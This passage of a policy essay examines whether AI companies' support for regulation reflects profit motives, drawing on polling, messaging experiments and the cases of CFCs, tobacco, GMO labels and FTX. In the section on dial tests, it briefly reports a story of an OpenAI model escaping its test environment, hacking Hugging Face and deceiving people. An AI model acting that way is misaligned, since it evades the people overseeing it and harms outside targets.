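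This directly tests how a proposer affects policy support, but it provides little evidence about the effect of a suspected profit motive. Sanders had no obvious commercial interest in the fund, so Republicans were probably reacting to his politics. The proposal also concerned who owns AI companies rather than how safely they operate. Still, the result suggests that a proposer's name can reduce support for a measure much more among his opponents than among the public as a whole. Anthropic's name could have a similar effect on Trump's supporters, since the president and Sacks have attacked the company.

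### Rewording the question

The AI Policy Institute wrote and ran a test of whether support for oversight persists when the wording changes. In June 2026 it put eight questions to 1,007 likely voters from online panels that people volunteer to join. Respondents chose between two approaches in five questions and said whether they supported a single proposal in the other three.

| Question | For oversight | For the alternative, or opposed |
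|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Focus on safety review or on AI's opportunities | 69% | 19% |
| Formal review, as for new drugs, or a light touch | 68% | 20% |
| Required or voluntary review | 65% | 22% |
| Government-led or company-led standards | 62% | 24% |
| Mandatory safety testing before release | 71% | 13% |
| A formal review process before release | 65% | 19% |
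| Federal national-security testing | 59% | 23% |

Oversight beat every alternative, but its lead depended on which alternative was offered. The 78% came from comparing it with a weak option, which imposed no rules and left all responsibility for illegal activity with the people who use AI. When the alternative was voluntary review, the lead fell from 70 points to 43. Voters aged 18 to 34 were less supportive of required review, with 50% in favour. The range from 59% to 78% doesn't isolate the effect of wording, because the table also includes changes of policy: national-security testing is a narrower measure than mandatory standards.

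Two questions about data centres give a cleaner comparison. Asked to choose between banning local data centres and allowing them with no AI-specific rules, 57% of respondents chose the ban. The share was 38% when the alternative was to allow them with safety, security and transparency requirements. People who say they want to stop something may therefore accept a regulated version if a pollster offers it.

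The institute attached objections to most of its options. The costs it describes include slower innovation, but not extra profits for large companies or the closure of small ones. Support for oversight persisted after people heard the objections, but the institute didn't test it against the charge of regulatory capture.

The question about government-led and company-led standards is the closest to the conjoint experiment, but government was preferred by 38 points in the former and only 3 in the latter. This is partly because Lundgren and Tallberg's figure averages seven countries, and respondents in some of them had no preference for government. The difference in method probably matters more. The institute asked about this one distinction, so everyone had to think about it, while the conjoint participants could decide by purpose and ignore the author. A voter who reads that a company wrote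 a bill may likewise pay little attention to that fact until an opponent makes it the main issue.

Two polls on California's SB 1047 show how much wording can change support. The 2024 bill, later vetoed, would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. The AI Policy Institute, which supported regulation, polled Californians in July 2024. The California Chamber of Commerce, a business group that opposed the bill, commissioned its own poll.

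| | AI Policy Institute | California Chamber of Commerce |
|---|---|---|
| What the question said the bill would do | Require safety tests, and make developers liable if their models caused catastrophic harm and they had not taken appropriate precautions | Create a state agency to determine how companies can develop AI models, and expose small start-ups to fines of tens of millions of dollars if they disobeyed state bureaucrats |
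| Opposing argument | None | Companies might leave California and take jobs and investment with them |
| Mention of gains for large companies | None | None |
| Support | 59% | 28% |
| Opposition | 20% | 46% |
| Unsure or neutral | 22% | 26% |

The polls differed by 31 points on support for the same bill. Each sponsor described the parts that suited it. The institute's question mentioned precautions against catastrophe but no costs, so respondents had little reason to object. The Chamber's question left out the bill's purpose, and its warning about small start-ups was misleading because the main duties applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train.

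The Chamber described a burden on small companies, which is close to the capture charge, but it didn't say that large companies would benefit. That would have been an awkward argument against SB 1047, since several large companies opposed the bill. The result shows that a one-sided account of a rule can reverse majority opinion without attacking the motives of the rule's supporters, but we can't tell which part of the account did so because the Chamber changed everything at once.

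### Warnings from executives and other messengers

The research firm Engagious used dial tests to study how people respond to warnings from AI executives. In these tests, participants turn a dial up or down as they listen to a message, so researchers can see which passages they like. The participants then discuss the message. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds, in late July and mid-August, with separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women.

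In the first round, Engagious used a script that gave warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei as the reason to worry about catastrophic risks. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Engagious then replaced the executives' warnings with the story of an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment, hacked targets including the AI company Hugging Face, and engaged in deception. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious judged that the change had a "sizable persuasive effect" and that people no longer dismissed future dangers as fearmongering.

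One explanation is that others could check whether the incident had happened, so listeners didn't need to trust anyone's motives, whereas they had to trust the executives' motives to believe their forecasts. But the comparison was not controlled, because Engagious also changed other parts of the script between the rounds. It replaced the argument that AI makes people dumber with one that it is dehumanising, and openly acknowledged that the danger sounded like science fiction. Conservatives may also have rejected the executives' warning because it seemed far-fetched or because they disliked the three men, rather than because they suspected a profit motive.

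Participants supported the firm's six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. These included government testing of AI systems, compulsory incident reports and a "kill switch" for crises. Conservatives supported the rules even though the executives' warning hadn't convinced them. They objected more to the general idea of "more regulation", because they distrusted bureaucracy. Some liberals worried that companies would ignore the rules or that the government would enforce them badly, and one woman asked who was "regulating the regulators".

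Engagious also tested an optimistic script arguing against regulation. Participants doubted many of its claims that AI would transform health, food production and the economy. Engagious reports no reaction to a claim that AI companies would profit from safety rules. It also doesn't name a client or give the number of participants. Dial groups are usually small and are not random samples, so these results are better for suggesting what to test than for estimating how many voters hold a given view.

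A larger experiment varied the messenger properly, though neither messenger had an obvious stake. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read about AI's environmental benefits, read about its environmental costs, or read nothing. The information came from either a scientist or a journalist reporting scientists' findings. Canada's Social Sciences and Humanities Research Council supported the work.

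The choice of messenger affected only one of the many outcomes, whether people preferred a refrigerator with AI, and with so many comparisons this result could easily be chance. This fits the earlier evidence that people do not automatically distrust an expert who speaks on a policy issue. It provides little evidence about how people respond to executives, since readers had no reason to think that either messenger would profit.

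The content of the message had much clearer effects. On a scale from −100 to 100, reading about AI's environmental harms lowered people's belief that AI would help the environment by 29 points. It raised their support for environmental regulation of AI companies by only 5 points, perhaps because most people already leaned towards regulation. An accusation that made people doubt a warning might therefore reduce support for the related rule much less than it reduced belief in the warning.

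Campaigners have mostly tested which danger to talk about. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages drawn from a list of eighteen, and asked them to pick the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about human extinction did worst. The researchers work for organisations that want to influence public debate about AI, including the Seismic Foundation and the campaign agency Blue State.

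A British trial had a similar result for extinction but not for jobs. In March 2026 Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different harms. According to the forum post *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, environmental harm scored 100 on an index of willingness to act, job losses 58 and extinction 14. In *How to mobilize people on AI risk experimental message testing*, the organisation had pitched tests of this kind to donors as a way to help AI safety campaigners. Neither experiment varied the speaker, so neither can show whether extinction warnings do badly because people suspect the motives of those who give them.

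The same forum post describes experiments by Hoes and Gilardi with 10,800 participants in the United States and the United Kingdom. They found that stories about existential risk made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about immediate harms. This is evidence against Shoker's worry about distraction as it applies to the public, though companies' warnings could still draw legislators' or journalists' attention away from present harms.

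In *Self-interest and preferences for the regulation of artificial intelligence*, Heinrich and Witko (2025) studied the listener's self-interest rather than the advocate's. They gave people news about how technology would affect either routine or white-collar work, and expected them to favour regulation more when the news was about their own type of job. The average effects were modest, but people who knew more about technology responded strongly. Knowledgeable listeners might also be quicker to work out what an advocate would gain, which is a reason to measure knowledge in tests of suspected motives.

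### The missing experiment

To measure the effect of suspected motives, researchers would have to show everyone the same rule and vary only what they read about its proposer. The rule could require every AI developer to let third-party evaluators test its most powerful models before release. Each participant would read one of seven versions, chosen at random.

| Version | Who proposes the rule | What participants read about its effects |
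|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody named | Nothing |
| 2 | Nobody named | Some small developers could not afford the tests |
| 3 | A large AI company | Nothing |
| 4 | A large AI company | Some small developers could not afford the tests, so the company would gain customers |
| 5 | A large AI company | The tests would cost the company more than it would gain |
| 6 | A non-profit testing group | Nothing |
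| 7 | A non-profit testing group | The group would earn fees from the tests |

Comparing the first and third versions would show the effect of the company's name alone. The second version is included because closing small developers is a reason to oppose the rule even if nobody intended it. If support fell by 8 points between versions 1 and 2, and by 12 between versions 3 and 4, only the extra 4 points could come from learning that the company would benefit. The fifth version would test whether people give an advocate credit for proposing something against its own interest, as they did with Walster's criminal. The last two would show whether a testing group's fees arouse the same suspicion as a company's profits.

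Participants would then answer separate questions about how far they trust the proposer to be honest about AI, how likely they think serious harm is without the tests, and whether the government should adopt the rule. The order of these questions should vary, because someone who has just called a company dishonest may feel obliged to oppose its proposal. The question about adopting the rule should offer several levels of support. Verasight found 89% in favour of such reviews, so a yes-or-no question would leave little room for support to rise.

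Researchers should end by asking participants what they think the proposer wanted and what it would gain. Without this check, finding no effect could mean either that people didn't mind the gain or that they hadn't taken it in, like many participants in the Norwegian greenwashing study.

The experiment would have to be large. If 70% of people support the rule in one version, researchers would need about 1,400 people per version to have an 80% chance of detecting support 5 points lower in another, or about 9,600 for all seven versions. Separating the effect of the company's gain from that of the harm to small developers requires comparing four versions at once, which would take about 2,700 people in each. Samples of this size are feasible, since Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed more than 14,000 people.

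Researchers should also repeat the experiment with a rule that gives the company power instead of restraining it, such as permission to agree with its rivals on how fast to develop AI. If distrust raises demand for restraints, learning about the company's gain should reduce support for the testing rule less than support for the permission.

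## Earlier disputes over ozone, tobacco, modified food and crypto

Nobody has run that experiment, but people in other industries have faced the same accusation over rules proposed long enough ago to judge. DuPont supported limits on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and Philip Morris supported federal control of cigarettes. Organic food producers supported labels on genetically modified food, and the head of a cryptocurrency exchange supported a law for such exchanges. All of them stood to gain from the rules they supported. The ozone and tobacco rules took effect, while the other two proposals failed.

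### DuPont and the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap, non-toxic gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that these gases drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. DuPont, the world's largest producer of CFCs, resisted most restrictions for the next twelve years. According to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), the company called the restrictions premature and costly but promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat.

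In September 1986 DuPont announced that it would support a United Nations agreement to limit emissions worldwide. It still saw no immediate danger, but said that scientists could not yet specify a safe rate of growth and might need decades to resolve the uncertainties.

DuPont also had commercial reasons to change its mind. After the United States restricted CFCs in spray cans in the 1970s, American factories could make more CFCs than companies could sell, and prices barely kept up with inflation for over a decade. Substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much, and only a few large companies had the skill and money to make them. But customers wouldn't pay for substitutes while they could still buy CFCs, so the new market depended on government limits. DuPont could expect little resistance from buyers, because CFCs were a small part of the cost of a refrigerator. If a refrigerator contained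 $2 worth of CFCs, for example, a substitute at ten times the price would add only $18.

European chemical companies suspected that a technical breakthrough in CFC substitutes had prompted DuPont's announcement. They had a conflict of interest too. In *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, Benedick (2005), who had been the chief American negotiator, told the US Senate that European companies wanted to preserve their dominance of the CFC market. He also said that his team had come across an official European instruction drafted on the letterhead of Atochem, a French producer.

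The Europeans were right that DuPont had a head start, but it had no finished product. *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner 2005) reports that DuPont spent about $70 million on substitutes in the late 1970s. It later dropped the research, decided in 1986 to revive it, and spent more than $45 million in 1989 alone. The company was fairly open about its position in a 1986 statement, which said it had already identified several alternatives that could reach the market in volume in roughly five years, given an incentive.

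DuPont asked for too little regulation of CFCs, whereas people who suspect a company of profiting from a rule tend to expect it to ask for too much. It wanted 20 to 30 years to replace CFCs, while the US Environmental Protection Agency wanted ten. In March 1988, according to the case study *Du Pont*, the company's chairman was still resisting dramatic cuts. Later that month an international panel reported that ozone was already declining over the northern hemisphere, and within a week DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether. The environmental lawyer David Doniger commented in the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers* that "a late conversion is better than no conversion at all".

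The suspicion didn't prevent an agreement. European producers at first accepted only limits that left room for growth, but in September 1987 their governments signed the Montreal Protocol. It required countries to freeze their use of CFCs and then halve production. DuPont supported the treaty only after American officials assured it that European rivals would gain no advantage.

Governments have since strengthened the treaty several times. They have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that administers the treaty. The World Meteorological Organization expects the ozone layer to return to its 1980 condition by about 2066 over Antarctica and by 2040 over most of the world (*Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, 2025). Unusual weather made the 2026 Antarctic ozone hole the seventh largest in 48 years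 of monitoring. But NOAA (2026), the American weather and oceans agency, reports that the hole could have been one to two million square miles larger if the harmful chemicals had stayed at their 2000 peak.

Some of DuPont's plans for the new market failed. Electronics companies learned to clean circuit boards with water-based solutions instead of waiting for DuPont's substitutes. In 1990 the US Congress taxed the extra profits that producers made as CFCs became scarcer. It also limited HCFCs, substitutes that DuPont had hoped would meet as much as 40% of future demand.

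The industry's interests did affect which substitutes replaced CFCs. Falkner writes that companies and officials wanted direct replacements for CFCs, and largely ignored warnings that HCFCs and another group, HFCs, might themselves need regulation. HFCs are powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments agreed to reduce them too.

### Philip Morris and the FDA

In 1996 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) claimed authority over cigarettes, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2000 that Congress had not given it any. Lawmakers then negotiated a bill that both health groups and Philip Morris, the country's largest cigarette company, could accept. The Senate passed a version in 2004 and the House passed one in 2008, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Tobacco Regulation* (2009). President Obama signed the final law in June 2009 and called it a step in the fight against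 tobacco companies. A spokesman for Altria, Philip Morris's parent company, replied, "It's important to remember we supported this," according to The Washington Times (2009).

The law let the FDA restrict cigarette advertising, remove harmful ingredients and decide which new tobacco products companies could sell. Philip Morris sold 50.4% of American cigarettes in late 2008 and could expect these powers to protect its lead. The Washington Examiner opinion column *Obama teams with Philip Morris to beat ‘tobacco industry’* argued that advertising limits would hardly hurt Marlboro, the company's main brand, but would crush smaller ones. The law also favoured established brands by exempting products already on the market by February 2007 from the approval process.

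Regulation could also help Philip Morris's reputation. The company's own market research found that 63% of the public thought FDA regulation would lead people to believe that cigarettes can be safe, according to the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF, 2005). A 1998 company legal paper proposed making the government responsible for informing smokers about the risks. Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks (2009), in *Compromise or Capitulation?*, took the proposal as a sign that the company hoped to shift legal liability away from itself.

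Rival cigarette makers called the bill the "Marlboro Monopoly Act". *Thank You for Regulating* (2014), a law review article, records that a health expert suggested a similar name, the "Marlboro Protection Act". According to Reason's *The Long Wait for FDA-Approved Cancer Sticks*, R.J. Reynolds and several other companies sued over the advertising limits in August 2009, and Philip Morris did not join them. This fits the rivals' accusation and suggests that the limits hurt Philip Morris less, although the company had just endorsed the law and would have looked foolish suing to block part of it.

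Health campaigners disagreed about the bill, though they agreed about the danger of smoking. The head of the American Heart Association, quoted in Wikipedia's *Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act*, saw an opportunity to "finally hold tobacco companies accountable". Michael Siegel, a professor of community health, thought the law "creates the appearance of regulation without allowing actual regulation". *Thank You for Regulating* cites a lobbyist for the American Lung Association who was at first cynical about Philip Morris's motives but came to believe that the company had really changed its aims.

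Others objected to specific provisions. The bill banned cigarette flavours such as strawberry and chocolate but exempted menthol, which was in about 70% of the cigarettes that African Americans smoked. One Black organisation withdrew its support over the exemption, according to an article listed in SourceWatch's *FDA tobacco bill watch*.

Glantz and colleagues went through the law clause by clause. They did not much mind that it stopped the FDA from banning cigarettes outright or reducing nicotine to zero. They were more worried about three other provisions:

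- *Preemption.* This is a federal law's power to override state laws on the same subject. The law left states free to restrict sales and advertising, but stopped them from setting their own standards for what goes into cigarettes.
- *Seats for the industry.* Two manufacturers' representatives and a tobacco grower would sit, without votes, on the committee that advised the FDA on science.
- *Grounds for lawsuits.* Before setting a product standard, the FDA had to consider whether it was technically achievable and whether it would create demand for smuggled cigarettes. Companies could argue in court that it had not done so properly.

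They feared a repeat of earlier measures that had ended up helping tobacco companies. The first federal law on cigarette warnings, in 1965, also stopped states from restricting cigarette advertising, and the warnings gave companies a defence when sick smokers sued them. In 1970 health advocates helped get cigarette advertisements off television, but this also ended the free anti-smoking messages that broadcasters were required to air, which had influenced people more than the advertisements did.

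Glantz and colleagues also thought that even a perfect law would benefit Philip Morris, because regulation tends to preserve the existing market, which the company led. If so, the company's gain alone can't be a reason to reject a law, since the same objection would apply to a perfect one. Their objections to particular clauses don't have this problem.

Philip Morris had been dishonest as well as self-interested. In 2006 a federal judge ruled that it and other tobacco companies had broken racketeering law by deceiving the public, and an appeals court upheld the decision in May 2009. Congress passed the tobacco law the following month. In Terwel's experiment, by contrast, students turned against carbon capture when a dishonest organisation supported it. The outcomes may have differed because the tobacco law restrained the company that had lied, and because legislators could rely on health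 groups' judgement instead of the company's.

The law has had mixed results. *Support for pictorial health warning labels on cigarette packages* reports that a court struck down the FDA's first picture warnings in 2012. The agency issued new ones in 2020, but cigarette makers were still getting them delayed in December 2022. The FDA proposed banning menthol cigarettes in 2022 and withdrew the proposal in January 2025.

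Philip Morris did not gain a monopoly. Its share of American cigarette sales fell from about 50% in 2009 to about 46% in 2024, by Altria's own figures, while Marlboro's stayed at about 42%. It might have lost more without the law, so these figures disprove only the strongest version of the rivals' charge. The share of American adults who smoke fell from about 21% in 2009 to about 11% in 2023. But smoking was already declining, the federal government sharply raised cigarette taxes in 2009, and many smokers later switched to e-cigarettes, so it is hard to say how much of the fall the law caused.

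### Labels on modified food

In November 2012 California voted on Proposition 37, which would have made it the first US state to require labels on genetically modified food. Consumer campaigners and organic food producers supported the measure. The producers stood to gain because organic food can't legally contain modified ingredients, so labels might have driven worried shoppers to their products. Lawyers also stood to gain, because the measure would have let people sue over missing labels without showing they had been harmed.

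Shortly before the vote, the opponents had $44.2 million, about six times the supporters' $7.4 million, according to *Proposition 37 News* (2012) in The Organic & Non-GMO Report, which favoured labels. CalCoastNews' *GMO prop drops in poll as spending against soars* (2012) lists the largest donors to the opposition as Monsanto, which sold modified seeds and gave $8.1 million, and DuPont, which gave $5.4 million.

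Support fell quickly after the opponents' television advertisements began. According to the NCC Washington Report (2012), a university poll for the Los Angeles Times in September found 61% in favour and 25% against. A month later the same pollsters found 44% in favour and 42% against. They questioned 1,504 registered voters by telephone, according to The Hagstrom Report's *Poll* (2012), so chance can't explain the 17-point fall. Truthout reported a larger drop in Pepperdine University polls, from 67% in mid-September to 48% in early October and 39% at the end of the month. Voters rejected the measure by 51.4% to 48.6%.

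The advertisements combined attacks on motives with other arguments. According to a summary of both sides' main arguments by UC Davis School of Law (2012), opponents claimed that the measure's exemptions catered to "special interests" and warned of "shakedown lawsuits" from trial lawyers. The claim about exemptions concerned whom the measure favoured, while the warning about lawsuits both attacked lawyers' motives and predicted that the lawsuits would be expensive.

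Opponents also claimed that the measure would raise a family's grocery bills by $400 a year and cost taxpayers millions. Neither claim depended on anyone's motives, so a voter who fully trusted the measure's supporters might still have voted against it to save $33 a month. Opponents disputed the warning itself as well, arguing that the measure conflicted with scientific studies of modified food.

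No poll measured which of these arguments changed people's minds. The best clue is *Prop 37 Appears to Be Losing Support* (2012) by the agricultural economist Jayson Lusk, who had studied voters' reactions during the campaign. It reported that people responded much more to negative advertisements than to positive ones, and that support depended on how much they expected labels to cost. This suggests that the price claim mattered, but the claims about lawyers and special interests may have mattered too. Some people may also have looked for information on their own, since one voter told the Los Angeles Times (*Prop. 37 is in dead heat amid ad blitz*) that the advertisements "made me start looking more into" modified plants.

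Each side accused the other of greed. Supporters of the labels called their opponents "pesticide and junk food companies". A voter who discounted claims from anyone with money at stake would have had to discount both the $400 figure and the case for labels, and might then have looked for an estimate from someone with no stake.

Proposition 37 never became law, so nobody can check how it would have affected prices in California. Vermont passed its own labelling law in 2014. Two years later Congress overrode it with a weaker national standard, which lets companies use a scannable code instead of words on the package.

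### Sam Bankman-Fried's exchange law

Sam Bankman-Fried founded and ran FTX, one of the world's largest cryptocurrency exchanges. In 2022 he lobbied for the Digital Commodities Consumer Protection Act, which Senators Debbie Stabenow, a Democrat, and John Boozman, a Republican, introduced that August. The bill would have had the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the federal futures regulator, regulate trading in Bitcoin and similar assets. It would have required trading platforms to register with the commission, control conflicts of interest and keep customers' money separate from their own. Bankman-Fried also gave about $40 million to candidates and political groups in that year's elections.

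He had several reasons to want the bill. FTX already owned an American exchange that the commission regulated, so it knew the agency. Registration would have reassured customers. The bill might also have hurt decentralised finance, a rival system in which people trade directly with one another through software. Such software often has no company behind it that could register.

In October 2022 Bankman-Fried published suggested standards that might require licences for people who ran decentralised trading websites, and a lawyer released a leaked draft of the bill. Critics within the industry, such as Erik Voorhees, who had founded a rival exchange, accused Bankman-Fried of accepting rules that would cripple his competitors. On 6 November Changpeng Zhao, who headed the largest exchange, Binance, announced that it would sell its holdings of FTX's token. He wrote that he would not support people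 who "lobby against other industry players behind their backs". His announcement helped start a rush of withdrawals from FTX, which filed for bankruptcy five days later.

FTX had secretly passed billions of dollars of customers' money to Bankman-Fried's trading firm. In 2023 a jury convicted him of fraud, and a judge later sentenced him to 25 years in prison. Soon after the bankruptcy, Kelsey Piper, a reporter at Vox, asked him whether his public support for good regulation had been mostly for show. He agreed that it was "just PR", though he later said he had been venting.

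The bill expired without a committee vote when that session of Congress ended in January 2023. Its sponsors argued that the collapse had made it more necessary, but the industry's objections had already delayed it, its best-known supporter was now in disgrace, and only weeks of the session remained. The House later passed broader bills, in 2024 and 2025, that also gave the commission authority over much of this trading.

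Bankman-Fried's insincerity didn't make the bill's provisions bad. The requirement to keep customers' money separate would have prohibited what he was doing, at least on platforms under American jurisdiction. FTX's main exchange was in the Bahamas, so the bill might not have protected most of its customers. But the FTX-owned American exchange that already operated under the commission's rules stayed solvent when the rest of the group collapsed.

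Critics of FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, correctly saw that he might benefit from the bill. They accused him of trying to weaken competitors, but the more serious problem was theft from customers. Inspecting FTX's accounts would have revealed more than asking why he supported regulation.

### What helped the rules that survived

| Rule | Supporter's likely gain | Main accusers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
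| Limits on CFCs | A market for DuPont's expensive substitutes | European producers | Treaty in 1987, and the ozone layer is recovering |
| FDA control of tobacco | Protection for Philip Morris's lead, image and legal position | Rivals, some health campaigners | Law in 2009, with mixed results |
| Labels on modified food | Sales for organic producers, cases for lawyers | Seed, chemical and food companies | Voters rejected it in 2012 |
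| Law for crypto exchanges | Official approval for FTX, burdens on its rivals | Others in the crypto industry | Expired in January 2023 |

In all four cases, the company that supported the rule had a real interest in it, and the accusation was partly true. So whether the accusation was true can't explain why two of the rules survived.

Independent evidence of the danger is a better candidate. Legislators could know that smoking kills without trusting Philip Morris. On ozone, about 150 scientists from several countries had worked on an assessment of nearly 1,100 pages, and Benedick insisted that American negotiators must never exaggerate its findings. Supporters of Proposition 37 had no comparable evidence that modified food was harmful.

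Governments signed the ozone treaty in 1987 on incomplete evidence. Benedick recalls that thirty years of measurements had shown no statistically meaningful loss of ozone over the middle latitudes, and that most scientists still thought the hole over Antarctica was an anomaly. Clearer proof came within months of the signing. The treaty set up expert panels so that governments could adjust the limits as they learned more, and the number of controlled chemicals grew from eight to over ninety. But evidence alone is not enough, since the crypto bill failed just as the harm to FTX's customers clearly showed the danger.

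Wide coalitions also helped the successful rules. The health groups behind the tobacco law had fought Philip Morris for decades and had no reason to protect its market share, so their support counted for more than the company's. Environmental groups, the Reagan administration and an alliance of about 500 companies that made or used CFCs all came to accept international limits. Supporters of the crypto bill had fewer well-known allies to rely on when Bankman-Fried was disgraced.

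When critics could check a measure's text, they could object to specific clauses instead of guessing at its advocates' intentions. The Montreal Protocol set stated limits on named chemicals. Glantz and colleagues could cite by number the sections of the tobacco law they disliked. The crypto bill's sponsors redrafted it in private, so its critics had to work from a leak. But Proposition 37 lost even though its full text was public, perhaps because its supporters could not change it once it was on the ballot, whereas a sponsor in Congress can sometimes satisfy critics by removing an exemption.

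Congress also dealt with suspicion of DuPont's profits more directly, by taxing part of the gain and restricting some of the substitutes while keeping the limits on CFCs. Legislators who suspect that a useful rule will enrich its proposer can reduce the profit and still keep the rule.

### Limits of the comparison

The four cases are famous, and they are not a random sample of rules whose supporters stood to profit. Many similar proposals probably failed in committee, and no historian studied them. DuPont's case may be well known because the company's interest matched the public's unusually well. Maxwell and Briscoe warned that climate policy would be harder, because the costs would fall heavily on a few industries.

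The cases also don't show how much damage the accusations did. Only Proposition 37 had repeated polls of the public, and its opponents campaigned on prices, lawyers and science at the same time, so the polls can't isolate the effect of suspicion. Measuring that effect on the other rules would require knowing how legislators or diplomats would have acted without it.

With only four cases, a pattern can easily appear by chance. Suppose someone lists ten features that have nothing to do with success, and each rule has a 50% chance of having each feature. The chance that at least one feature appears in both successful rules and neither failed one is about 48%. The real pattern also has other plausible explanations. Diplomats and legislators worked on the ozone and tobacco rules for years, for instance, while voters decided on food labels after a few weeks of advertisements, and the crypto bill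 had only five months before the session ended.

A powerful company may support a rule because the rule is already likely to pass. By 1986 DuPont's environmental manager believed that strict American limits on CFCs were inevitable unless the industry acted. Philip Morris had planned for FDA regulation for more than a decade. Companies that expect to lose may support a rule so that they can influence its contents. Their support would then be common among successful rules even if it did not help those rules pass.

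## Whether AI companies' conduct fits the accusation

People who suspected DuPont can now compare what the company asked for with what it gained. AI companies have a shorter record, but it includes warnings that predate the companies, letters about state bills and a draft federal law that leaked in October 2026. The table shows how this record should look if each suspicion is true and how it should look if it is false.

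| Suspicion | If it is true | If it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Danger as advertising | Leaders warn most when they need money, and other sellers of AI copy them | Leaders warned before they had anything to sell, and still warn when it costs them |
| Extinction as distraction | Companies resist rules about present harms | Companies leave such rules alone or support them |
| Rules that keep out competitors | Companies back costs that small developers must also pay | Companies back exemptions for small developers |
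| Weak rules that prevent strict ones | Companies back rules with little force that override stronger ones | Companies ask for more than legislators will pass |
| Friendly evaluators | Companies want to choose and pay their own evaluators | Companies accept evaluators whom someone else approves |

Backing weak rules to prevent strict ones is also a form of regulatory capture. But it would lead to too little regulation, whereas Sacks accuses Anthropic of seeking too much.

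### Whether the leaders believe their warnings

In his October 2026 defence of the companies, Alexander began with experts who don't work for them. He cited a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers, most of them academics, who had presented papers at large AI conferences. Over half thought there was at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, and 72% wanted safety research to have higher priority. He also listed people who had left AI companies and continued to warn about AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, for example, quit OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, a refusal that could have cost him $2 million in shares.

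Alexander slightly overstated this point when he wrote that neither Geoffrey Hinton nor Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI who now campaign about its dangers, was affiliated with a major AI company. Hinton worked at Google until 2023, so he belongs with the people who left. The survey is better evidence because most of the researchers had no shares to promote. It shows that the warning doesn't depend on the companies' interests, but not whether any particular rule is good.

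Alexander's second argument was that the leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. In a recorded conversation in October 2013, when he did not work in technology, Amodei discussed the risk that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity. In 2017, as an ordinary employee of OpenAI, he said on a podcast that he feared an arms race between developers and hoped to make them cooperate. His 2026 call for a coordinated slowdown resembles what he wanted in 2017, when he had no lead to protect.

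Altman has been less consistent. In February 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. By November 2023 he was saying he didn't think people would go extinct, and an essay he published in September 2024 did not mention extinction, according to The Obsolete Newsletter, which covers AI and capitalism. One reader of the newsletter suggested that Altman had used the fear to attract money and staff to OpenAI, then dropped it when it became inconvenient. The newsletter's writer guessed that Altman had believed what he wrote in 2015. Either way, his warnings became milder while OpenAI was raising billions of dollars, whereas the simple version of the advertising theory predicts that they would become stronger.

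Other technology executives did not copy the warnings either. In late 2024, Musk was the only current head of a very large technology company to say explicitly that AI might end humanity. Nadella said he was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving, Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the fear overhyped, and Huang compared AI to a microwave oven. In 2014, Zuckerberg reportedly invited Musk to dinner to persuade him to stop scaring people, because Zuckerberg did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do harm. All of these men expected to profit from AI and apparently thought that fear would hurt sales or invite regulation. A start-up without established products might still gain from warnings that would only harm Amazon.

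Alexander's third argument was that the alleged plots would be "incredibly dumb". A company that calls its own product dangerous gives officials a reason to restrict it and customers a reason to avoid it. Anthropic gave investors a similar warning in the document it filed before its share sale. *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) quotes passages warning that the company's advocacy could bring "political backlash" and that the rules it favoured could "slow our growth relative to competitors". Such filings are weak evidence of what a company's leaders expect, because they list almost every conceivable risk, partly to protect the company from lawsuits. But Anthropic had already faced political backlash, with Trump calling it an "out-of-control, Radical Left AI company".

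A company could still follow an unwise plan, however, and a warning that repels voters might attract investors. Anthropic's share sale in November raised more than $81 billion, the most in history (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #86*). Investors also had an ordinary reason to buy, because by August the company's revenue was running at $65 billion a year, more than seven times the rate at the end of 2025 (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*). The share price therefore doesn't show how much the warnings added.

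Amodei gave his warning for years when he had nothing to sell, which is strong evidence that he believes it. Altman probably believed his own warning in 2015, but his later statements make his present view harder to judge. Gavin Baker, the investor who was sure in September that Amodei was sincere, still opposed Amodei's plan. That is reasonable, because a belief Amodei held in 2013 can explain why he wants rules but can't show that the rules his company lobbies for in 2026 are the right ones.

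### What the companies did about two California bills

In May 2023 Altman asked for a licensing agency, in the best-known case of an AI executive requesting regulation. The following month *Time* reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to weaken parts of the EU's AI Act. In 2022 the company had told them that GPT-3, its main language model at the time, was not in itself a high-risk system.

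OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, California's 2024 bill on catastrophic harm from AI. OpenAI argued that the federal government should regulate such risks, and Meta argued that the bill would discourage companies from releasing open models. Musk, whose company xAI would also have had to comply, supported the bill.

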